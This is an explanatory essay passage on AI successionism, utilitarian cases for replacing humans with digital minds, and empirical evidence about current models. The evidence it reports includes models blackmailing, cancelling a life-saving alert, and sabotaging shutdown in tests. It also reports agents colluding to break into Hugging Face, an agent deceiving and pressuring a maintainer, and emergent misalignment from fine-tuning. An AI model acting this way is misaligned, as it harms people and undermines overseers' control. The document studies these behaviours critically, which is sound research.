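An agreement to slow down would remove this pressure, and AI systems might find one easier to reach than governments do if they could inspect each other's software. But if none of them cared about people, their agreement could leave people's land and food unprotected. Coordination would help people mainly by letting an AI hold back without losing much to its rivals, so that even a weak reason to spare people could be enough.

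### Could people defend their share?

People would have some defences if no AI had taken over. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that the remedies for this kind of disempowerment are political, because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. It adds that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that working out where is a hard economic question.

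Pensioners are some evidence for this view. Most have stopped working, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and a government that cut them off would have to rely on soldiers and officials with elderly parents. Kulveit and colleagues worry that once AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and staffed the police, elections might continue while having less and less effect on what the government did.

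*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like theirs for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This criticism is reasonable, since millions of people who could no longer afford food would be unlikely to accept this. Strikes, riots or new governments could stop the construction of data centres long before people became powerless. But a crisis could also make things worse. A government facing unrest might automate its police sooner, and one facing a war might drop any limits it had placed on AI.

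People could also use AI to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with an automated economy. A delegate could read a 10,000-page bill overnight, warn its client about a bad land sale, or negotiate with millions of other delegates to support the same tax. This might solve one of the main problems in their scenario, that people may not notice what is happening or may fail to organise against it.

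Such delegates would have to be trustworthy, and companies and governments would have AI working for them too. A landlord's delegate, for example, would faithfully try to raise the rent. Delegates also don't create bargaining power, so they could do little for a person with no job, no property and a vote that no longer counted. They would be most useful if people had them early, while employers still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers.

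## Do some people want digital minds to replace biological ones?

Some people would deliberately hand the future to machines. They regard digital minds as humanity's natural heirs, and a few would accept human extinction. Competition, by contrast, could push people aside without anybody wanting it. If developers built an AI to replace humanity, it would not be misaligned, because it would be doing what they intended. They might also help it gain power.

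The best evidence of what these people want is their own statements. We can estimate how many digital minds a given amount of energy could support, but whether replacing biological minds would be good is a moral judgement.

### Who expects replacement, and who welcomes it?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularised the idea that machines could be humanity's children in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as saying that he was less alarmed than many people because he saw future machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

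Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, now defends a similar view. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the 2024 Turing Award. In the university's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he calls AI "the natural continuation of what humans are". He recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*.

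In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton gave four reasons why he thinks succession is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation runs the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Sutton counts "augmented humans" as possible successors. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Everybody dies eventually, but that doesn't excuse hastening someone's death. Sutton told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, and that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

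This is hard to reconcile with some of his other remarks about AIs killing everybody, which would certainly impose a change on people. In one that Yudkowsky and Soares quote on the website for their book, he imagines this happening and asks, "is it so bad?" When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

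Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is another apparent supporter. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls him arguing at a party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as Futurism reports in *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, that AIs are literally our descendants, because they inherit our culture and evolution doesn't require DNA. He says evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. But he also thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that do the least harm to our other descendants, which would count against an AI that killed people's children.

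Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor". He describes his interview series on the subject, which includes *Joscha Bach*, as a search for intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further.

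The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The event was invitation-only, so we can't infer from it how common this view is. Faggella told one speaker, who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. But even if the view is rare, a few people in control of a powerful AI could act on it.

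Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, suggests that this view might appeal to AI developers in particular because many of them know the arguments that their work is dangerous, and they can feel better about it if they believe that replacing humanity would be heroic. This may help explain why the view spreads, but it doesn't show that the view is false. As one commenter pointed out, somebody could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety.

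Other people expect replacement without welcoming it. In a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, guessed that people would either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) Altman preferred the merger, which he said could be as mild as becoming close friends with a chatbot, though Truthdig interprets him as thinking that extinction is the best case.

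In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", though better than everybody dying.

Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers thought he was endorsing human replacement, as Torres notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), but the post doesn't mention what should happen to people afterwards.

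In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres warns that some people who reject replacement by AI still want our biological species to disappear. They hope to become digital themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Whether they would survive depends on whether a copy is the same person. Either way, anyone who wanted to stay biological would have reason to worry about them as well as about people who want AI to replace us.

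### More lives from the same energy

The strongest argument for replacement starts from the idea that a mind's moral worth doesn't depend on what it is made of. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a forum post about a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, calls this the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination. Under this principle, if a computer felt a toothache exactly as a person does, its pain would matter just as much.

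Another part of the argument is that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is much better than any human at turning resources into well-being.

The table gives estimates of how many digital minds could run on the 10 kilowatts allowed earlier for one person's food and habitat. It uses the earlier figures for emulating a human brain, and Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for software that does the same tasks more simply.

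| Kind of digital mind | Power per mind | Minds per 10 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated brain, today's chips | 26 to 340 kilowatts | 0.03 to 0.4 |
| Emulated brain, chips 200 times as efficient | 130 watts to 1.7 kilowatts | 6 to 77 |
| Simpler software, today's chips | 1 kilowatt | 10 |
| Simpler software, chips 200 times as efficient | 5 watts | 2,000 |

In the most favourable case in the table, the energy that supports one person could support 2,000 digital minds. Running the minds faster doesn't change this comparison, because a mind that runs ten times as fast also uses about ten times as much power. The digital minds might also be happier, if engineers could design them to be.

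*Total utilitarianism* is the view that we should maximize total well-being. If each of the 2,000 digital lives would be as good as the person's, a total utilitarian who had to choose between the person and the digital lives would choose the digital lives.

Almost all of the gain comes from redirecting the resources that kept the person alive, because the energy in her body would run one 5-watt mind for only about three years. But an AI that had decided to stop feeding her would have no reason to spare her body if it could gain anything by using it.

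In an essay about humanity's attitude to AI, Carlsmith, the researcher who estimated the brain's computing power, writes that utilitarianism is "omnicidal, too – at least in theory, and given enough power". A utilitarian AI might turn everything into what some philosophers call *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human bodies produce pleasure far less efficiently, so such an AI would use their atoms for something else, as a paperclip maximiser would.

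A total utilitarian also wouldn't be swayed by how small a share of an AI's resources it takes to spare people, because they would compare how many good lives the same resources could support. At 5 watts each, the Earth's sunlight alone could support 35 quadrillion digital minds, or over four million for every person alive.

Few utilitarians want anybody to do this. Many think that people should follow ordinary rules against killing and stealing, because those who break them for the greater good tend to miscalculate and make things worse. That is a good reason for humans to follow the rules, but it would be less convincing to a superintelligence that rarely miscalculated and had nobody to fear.

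### Can good lives outweigh a refusal?

The 2,000 digital minds don't exist yet, so nobody suffers if they are never created. On some views, making existing people happy is good but making new happy people is not, so there would be no reason to kill somebody to make room for new minds. Once the minds exist, however, they also have lives to lose. If we want to avoid a conflict between their claims and ours, we therefore have a reason to limit how many digital minds we create.

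*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways in which digital minds might outweigh people. A single digital mind might benefit more from some resource than any person could, or many digital minds might benefit more in total. The difference matters because someone might give a scarce medicine to the patient who would gain the most from it and still deny that many small benefits could justify a death. This distinction alone doesn't defeat Shulman and Bostrom's argument, because the benefits in question are whole lives rather than small benefits.

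A more direct objection is that people have rights that a larger total of pleasure does not override. Carlsmith thinks decent people give some weight to what others want, even others with very different values. He imagines a group of law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips. It would be wrong for their neighbours to take the metal, even if they thought it was being wasted. By the same reasoning, a digital mind shouldn't seize a pensioner's house on the grounds that it could produce more pleasure than she does with the same energy.

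Carlsmith then imagines the group becoming more powerful than everyone else combined, only through honest work and fair trade. They respect other people's property, but they turn most of the universe into paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things. The same distinction applies to digital minds. If they outnumbered people by settling other planets, people might lose influence over the future without anyone violating their rights. But digital minds would be aggressors if they converted people's bodies to other uses, even if the digital minds were very happy.

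Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity would have to use force or trickery. The one exception is if everyone decides to upload themselves or stop having children. But if even one person refuses, the majority can't consent to her death on her behalf. Sutton says change should be voluntary, and if he means this strictly, it would rule out converting anyone who didn't want it.

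Some defenders of replacement reply that this objection is just prejudice in favour of our own species. That would be a fair criticism of somebody who thought digital minds could never matter, but it doesn't answer the view that nobody, human or digital, should kill others to make room for happier minds.

### Would the successors be worth having?

As far as anyone knows, a system can be intelligent without being conscious. *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions, raises the possibility that the designs that produce consciousness have little or no commercial value. In that case, companies competing to build useful AI might never build a conscious one. But some researchers are copying features that scientists associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that shares information across the whole system, because they think these features will make AI more capable.

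A total utilitarian who maximises expected value could still favour replacement while doubting that digital minds are conscious. If there were only a 1 per cent chance that the 2,000 minds felt anything, their expected value would still be 20 good lives, against one for the person. But replacing everybody at once would be a strange gamble, because there would be a 99 per cent chance of ending all experience.

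Faggella's argument is vulnerable here too. If consciousness is what makes humanity precious, replacing people with unconscious machines would destroy it. His case for a worthy successor therefore gives nobody a reason to hand over to an AI until they know it is conscious.

Even a conscious successor might fill the universe with things that nobody should want. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page by Yudkowsky and Soares on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a parable about an AI that kills everybody and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex, and no two puppets say the same thing, but there is no audience. The AI never had feelings, and it has long since taken itself apart to save resources. A superintelligence may therefore be as interesting as some people hope and still create nothing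 of value.

Hanson might answer that AIs already inherit much of human culture, so their values will probably be closer to ours than this. AIs do learn from human writing, but a system can learn to write movingly about friendship without having or wanting friends. How many of our values AIs inherit will depend on training, and nobody can yet guarantee that they will inherit the ones worth keeping.

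### Sharing the universe

Digital minds can exist without people disappearing. Shulman and Bostrom looked for an arrangement that would suit both. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything.

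People could also do very well with only a small share of the resources. Digital minds might make the economy vastly larger. If it grew a millionfold, a ten-thousandth of it would be 100 times the size of today's entire economy. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would give each of 8 billion people nearly 5 terawatts, or about a quarter of the world's current energy use.

The split would be a disaster if it came too early, because a ten-thousandth of today's energy use is only a quarter of a watt per person, and a human body needs 100 watts of food. People would therefore need a guaranteed minimum while industry was confined to Earth, and could accept a small percentage only after industry had grown enormously.

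Humans would also need some way to keep their share. If every digital mind could vote, whoever controlled 8 billion copies could match humanity's votes. Running that many at 5 watts each would take 40 gigawatts, about 0.2 per cent of the world's present energy use. *Digital Minds* warns that the digital population could grow very quickly because software is easy to copy. A fixed share for humans as a group would protect them better than equal shares for every mind, but only if the digital majority continued to respect it.

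Giving digital minds no say would be an unfair solution. Carlsmith argues that if people already share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally, having different values isn't a good enough reason to exclude them, since many humans have different values too. This argument doesn't oblige people to tolerate an AI that wants to murder them or torture other minds. It also gives people a strong reason to settle how they will share power before creating billions of digital minds with a claim to it.

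### Is there any hurry?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of what draws people to digital successors. They care about minds that run on transistors, including minds with values nothing like ours, and they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they think a superintelligence built in a rush would probably kill everybody and then prevent other civilisations from flourishing. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, since people who want a universe full of different kinds of mind can't let it be controlled by a mind that would allow only one. They see no conflict between protecting people and caring about digital minds, because they think delaying superintelligence would be best for both.

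Their view depends on their judgement that a hasty attempt would go badly. But even someone who thinks it would probably go well should hesitate if they care about the total number of good lives. Waiting a century would lose about 2 parts in 100 million of the reachable universe, by the earlier estimate of how fast galaxies pass out of reach. If a century of research raised the chance of a good outcome by even one percentage point, the expected gain would be several hundred thousand times the loss.

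That calculation leaves out people alive now who might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. For them, a century's delay would be a very large loss. The calculation also assumes that somebody could make everyone wait. Sutton's point that nobody runs the whole world is a serious objection to that assumption, whether or not the successors would be worth having.

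## What do experiments and incidents show about current systems?

Researchers can put today's AI systems in situations where somebody's welfare or consent conflicts with a goal. In 2026, they could also study real incidents in which AI agents ignored limits that people had set. Nobody can test a superintelligence, so what these results imply about far more capable AI is a matter of judgement.

### Blackmail and a cancelled alert

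In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of "agentic misalignment". *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper about AI agents that cover up crimes, summarises the set-up. Researchers gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company that might replace the model. The model also knew about an employee's affair, which it could use for blackmail.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of test runs, according to Fortune (2025). The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version of the test, an executive's life depended on an emergency alert that the model could cancel. Anthropic has since written that leading models took harmful actions in this scenario too.

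Anthropic called the version with the alert "extremely contrived". Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, warn that researchers in this field often fail to rule out simpler explanations, such as role-play or confusing instructions. In another experiment, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. According to a follow-up, much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The explanation matters a great deal for predicting what a model will do elsewhere, but cancelling the alert would kill the executive even if the model was only role-playing.

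Anthropic says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has got full marks on this evaluation and never resorts to blackmail, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. The company blamed the earlier results on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* compares two ways of training a model not to resort to blackmail. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on made-up scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The second method used examples of an AI giving difficult advice about a dilemma it did not face itself. This produced the same improvement with a 28th of the data, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to behave in the test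 scenarios.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and a perfect score can't rule out rare failures. If a model blackmailed nobody in 1,000 runs, its true rate of blackmail could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit applies only to situations like those tested. When Anthropic simulated a wider range of workplaces in a 2026 follow-up, it found new kinds of misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript.

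### Farm workers and furniture

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested how models acting as managers choose between two options when one meets a business target but harms people. In one scenario, the model had to increase crop yields, and the more productive method would injure some of the farm workers. The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios like this and another 1,012 in which the only harm is to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

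| Model | Avoided harming people | Did not choose the target over objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% |

The last column includes any refusals to answer. When Simhi and colleagues asked the models directly how harmful the options were, the answers agreed with human judgements. The models that chose the harmful options therefore generally recognised the harm but prioritised the target.

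Claude Sonnet 4 looks the safest, but it protected furniture almost as often as people. It may have avoided anything described as damage, giving little extra weight to harm to people. That would still protect people, at least when someone clearly described the harm to the model. GPT-4o harmed people much more often but distinguished more sharply between people and furniture.

All the models became more careful as the share of people harmed rose. Adding a sentence that stressed the importance of the goal reduced some models' safety scores by ten percentage points or more. The test's main weakness is that the models only had to name one of two options, so it can't show whether they would carry out a harmful plan step by step. The models also date from 2025, so the table can't show how 2026 models would choose.

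### How many lives for one life?

Another way to find out how much a model cares about people is to ask it to compare outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models a long series of choices between pairs of outcomes, about 500 outcomes in all, and worked out a score for each outcome from the choices. For lives and other things that come in quantities, they fitted the scores to a curve:

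U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for each group of people. Each additional life adds less to the score. To find the exchange rate between two groups, they calculated how many lives in one group scored as much as a given number in the other.

GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also implied that the model valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. Small differences in score can produce large exchange rates, so these results may be less alarming than they seem. If a is 1 for both groups and b differs by 2.3, one life in the first group is worth ten in the second. Halving the difference in b would reduce that to about three.

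The wording of the question also has a large effect. The original question asked which state of the world the model preferred, without saying that the people in the other option would die. When a critic reran the test on GPT-4o and stated that they would, the exchange rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different situations. He added that exchange rates also move much closer to one-to-one when models reason before answering.

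Later studies found similar problems in newer models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. This ratio was 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only Claude model they tested.

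One result from Trhlik and colleagues bears directly on whether an AI would put itself before people. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. The researchers did not test whether the model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user wanted to hear.

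The preferences aren't consistent even within a single context. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should never choose an outcome less often when it gets better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed this test in 59 per cent of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 74 per cent. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, but the larger model's lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply become more coherent as they get larger.

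There is little comparable evidence about how the newest models value lives. Arctotherium ran a similar test on models newer than GPT-4o and found that only xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing people equally across race and sex, according to a summary of *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers newer systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures how they rank prominent people, companies and countries, not how they would trade one life for another.

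### Do models act on these preferences?

A model might rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving people of a nationality it favoured, and others low.

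Other AI models then judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, the entry written for the favoured outcome won 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models that wrote the entries were capable of better work, because urging them to try harder produced the winning entry 77 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence against treating GPT-4o's exchange rates as a set of goals. If a model won't write a slightly better essay to save the people it supposedly favours, it seems unlikely to plot on their behalf. The experiment tested only writing quality, though, and a preference might still affect which of two actions a model chooses.

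The models did respond to harmful causes. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only about 40 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. That training seems to have affected how the models worked as well as their stated preferences.

### How easily can training undo this?

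If developers can train a model to avoid harming people, someone else might train it to harm them, perhaps by accident. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code and made hostile statements about humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

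Later experiments suggest how such narrow training could have such broad effects. In a version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B, researchers found a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour. Adding the pattern to a normal copy of the model made up to half of its answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned copy made the misalignment disappear. A model's good behaviour towards people may therefore depend partly on something simple enough for a little training to reverse.

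The rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and found that 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Some seemingly malicious answers may just be an effect of unusual training.

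*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad examples. When researchers matched the lengths, they could make a model misaligned, realign it and make it misaligned again.

Asking a model about its own values doesn't reliably detect misalignment. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the models gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned.

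Newer models may be somewhat harder to corrupt. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models that anyone can download and retrain, and the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. However, susceptibility did not fall steadily from older to newer models, and eight models are too few to establish a trend.

Anthropic's theory about stories of evil AI suggests another remedy, which is to train models first on text about well-behaved AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models first trained on different mixtures of text. Those trained on more text about well-behaved AI, or less text about AI in general, behaved better at first. But all four became misaligned after further training on the kinds of examples that cause emergent misalignment. Early training text may shape how a model treats people, but in these tests it did not make that treatment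 hard to change.

### Does training for results make models seek power?

Training a model to achieve goals might teach it to seek more resources and its own continued survival, since both help with almost any goal. This is most likely to happen during reinforcement learning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could check.

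Sixteen of these copies did the same 76 tasks, which test whether a model reasons in favour of actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Before training on preferences or rewards | 19 |
| After training on which of two answers is better | 29 |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 35 |
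| After all the reinforcement learning | 9 |

This kind of reasoning became more common early in the reinforcement learning, then fell below its starting level. In a larger version of the model, which the researchers tested only before and after the training, the rate also fell, from 36 to 22 per cent.

The peak is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers there, barely above chance, though it agreed on 88 per cent at the end. The final fall also looks smaller when measured by the judge's average score, which went from 0.30 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

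The study is evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. It is weaker evidence about AI agents that work for hours with access to real computers, because money or an extra password could be very useful to an agent on a long job but is of little use to a model answering an automatically graded question.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a short independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

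On that reading, the agents acted without Hugging Face's consent to get information that would help them with a task, not out of hostility toward the company. This resembles the displacement scenarios, though on a far smaller scale and with no threat to anyone's life. The roughly 500 agents that did not join may have held back on principle, or they may just have been working on something else.

Motives are harder to establish than actions, because investigators have to interpret what the agents wrote. But wanting to understand the scoring is a plausible motive for systems that developers train by rewarding high scores. This motive also shows that an ordinary task can be enough to lead an AI to disregard other people's property, even without a strange final goal.

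The other case comes closer to treating a person as a resource. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, a person who looks after a program that others use. The agent treated the maintainer as a means to its goal. It also hid who was behind the messages, so the maintainer could not decide whether to deal with an AI at all.

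The case shows that an AI agent was willing to deceive and pressure a person, but it is weak evidence about how the agent would behave if more were at stake. The incident was not a catastrophe, and people often manipulate each other in similar ways. A person who invents a few supporters to win an argument may still be horrified at the thought of killing someone. We also can't infer from a single case how often agents deceive and pressure people.

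### Would a more capable system behave the same way?

A pessimist can read this evidence as a preview of how more capable AI will treat people. Models in ManagerBench recognised that an action would hurt people and often chose it anyway. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed a boundary for something as minor as a test score. Models' concern for people changes with the wording of a question, and a little bad training can reverse it. On this reading, companies will keep rewarding AI for getting results, and more capable systems will have more ways to get them at people's expense.

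An optimist can point to the concern for people that developers have already instilled. On Anthropic's own test, blackmail rates in Claude models fell from 96 per cent to roughly zero in less than a year of new releases. Models work less well for harmful causes, even when nobody asks them to hold back. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, although they were less willing to have their values changed. Developers don't have to create this concern from nothing, because models learn from human writing, much of which is about caring for others.

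Both readings fit the results because every test so far has involved systems that people can still switch off and retrain. Under those conditions, an AI that cares about people and one that has only learned what its developers reward may behave the same way. They would differ most when nobody could correct them, a situation researchers can't safely create. A more capable system may also be better at recognizing when it is being tested.

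The incidents are just as hard to extrapolate. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score might do far more harm with more power, or might stop once it had the score. Its successors will also be trained differently, so they may not have the same goals.

Researchers can now measure how far a model's good behaviour extends beyond the situations it was trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the blackmail test but often misbehaved in other situations, and later models did so less often. This is modest evidence that developers are getting better at teaching general restraint. If later models did well only on tests that resembled their training, the pessimistic reading would become more likely.

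The tests also present a different choice from the one a superintelligence would face. In ManagerBench, harming people improved the business result by 10 or 50 per cent, and several models chose differently depending on the size of the gain. An AI that left the Earth its sunlight would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A model that would injure farm workers to improve a harvest by 10 per cent might not do so for a gain of a billionth, and none of these experiments tested a gain that small.

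## Would a misaligned AI care enough to spare people?

Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that had taken over would need only a very weak reason to do it. Training might have left it with a slight preference for people to survive, or it might expect somebody else to reward it for sparing them, or both. Researchers disagree sharply about both possibilities. The estimates here are personal judgements, and the arithmetic only shows what follows from them.

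### Why slight care might be hard to instil

Soares says briefly at the end of *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means care that would last after the AI had become extremely capable and thought hard about its own goals, so a chatbot that is kind today would not prove him wrong.

One of his reasons is what Yudkowsky and others call the *fragility of value*, the idea that an AI could share nearly all human values and still create a terrible future because it lacked one of them. In 2009, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that valued everything people value except novelty. It would work out the best possible day and repeat it forever.

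The problem gets worse as an AI gains more options. Suppose an AI judges human lives by their health, safety and length, but gives no weight to freedom. While its powers are limited, it improves its score by funding hospitals and making roads safer. Once it can do almost anything, the plan with the highest score might be to keep everyone sedated in a padded room. Its values have not changed, but it can now satisfy them by sacrificing what they leave out.

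In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that holds all human values weakly from one that holds only some of them. The first might give people a small but pleasant share of the universe, while the second might give them something they would hate. They therefore think it is a mistake to expect an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time to be 95 per cent nice.

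They doubt that even a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" would be enough, because an AI's other preferences would distort it, just as pug breeders' taste for flat faces distorted their fondness for dogs. The AI could also interpret the preference in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

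In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not learn to care just by becoming more intelligent, as some people hope. They say human emotions are only one way to do certain jobs. Curiosity leads people to useful information, but an AI could instead estimate the value of a piece of information and go and get it. They think the same is true of friendship and most other human feelings, so an AI that started without them would have no reason to add them. They compare adding such feelings to taking a pill that would make you want nothing except tiny titanium cubes, which you have no reason to take now even though you would be glad of it afterwards.

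These arguments are convincing about an AI that wants to run people's lives, but less so about one that would leave people alone. A government can forbid ships to land on an isolated tribe's island without knowing what the tribe thinks makes a good life. One commenter on Soares's essay suggested that AI trained on human culture might acquire this kind of respect for boundaries. Such an AI would not want to create human beings, but it would avoid trampling on those who already existed. It would still need some idea of what counts as trampling, such as whether dimming the Sun by 1 per cent does, but that seems much easier to get roughly right than a complete account of human values.

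### Why slight care might come easily

Christiano thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are far too confident about how an advanced AI would think. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that minds acquire their preferences in a messy way and that most minds probably don't have simple, coherent ones. An AI could come to care a little about people because they had created it, dealt with it, or once seemed important. He could imagine putting the chance that an AI would care slightly as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

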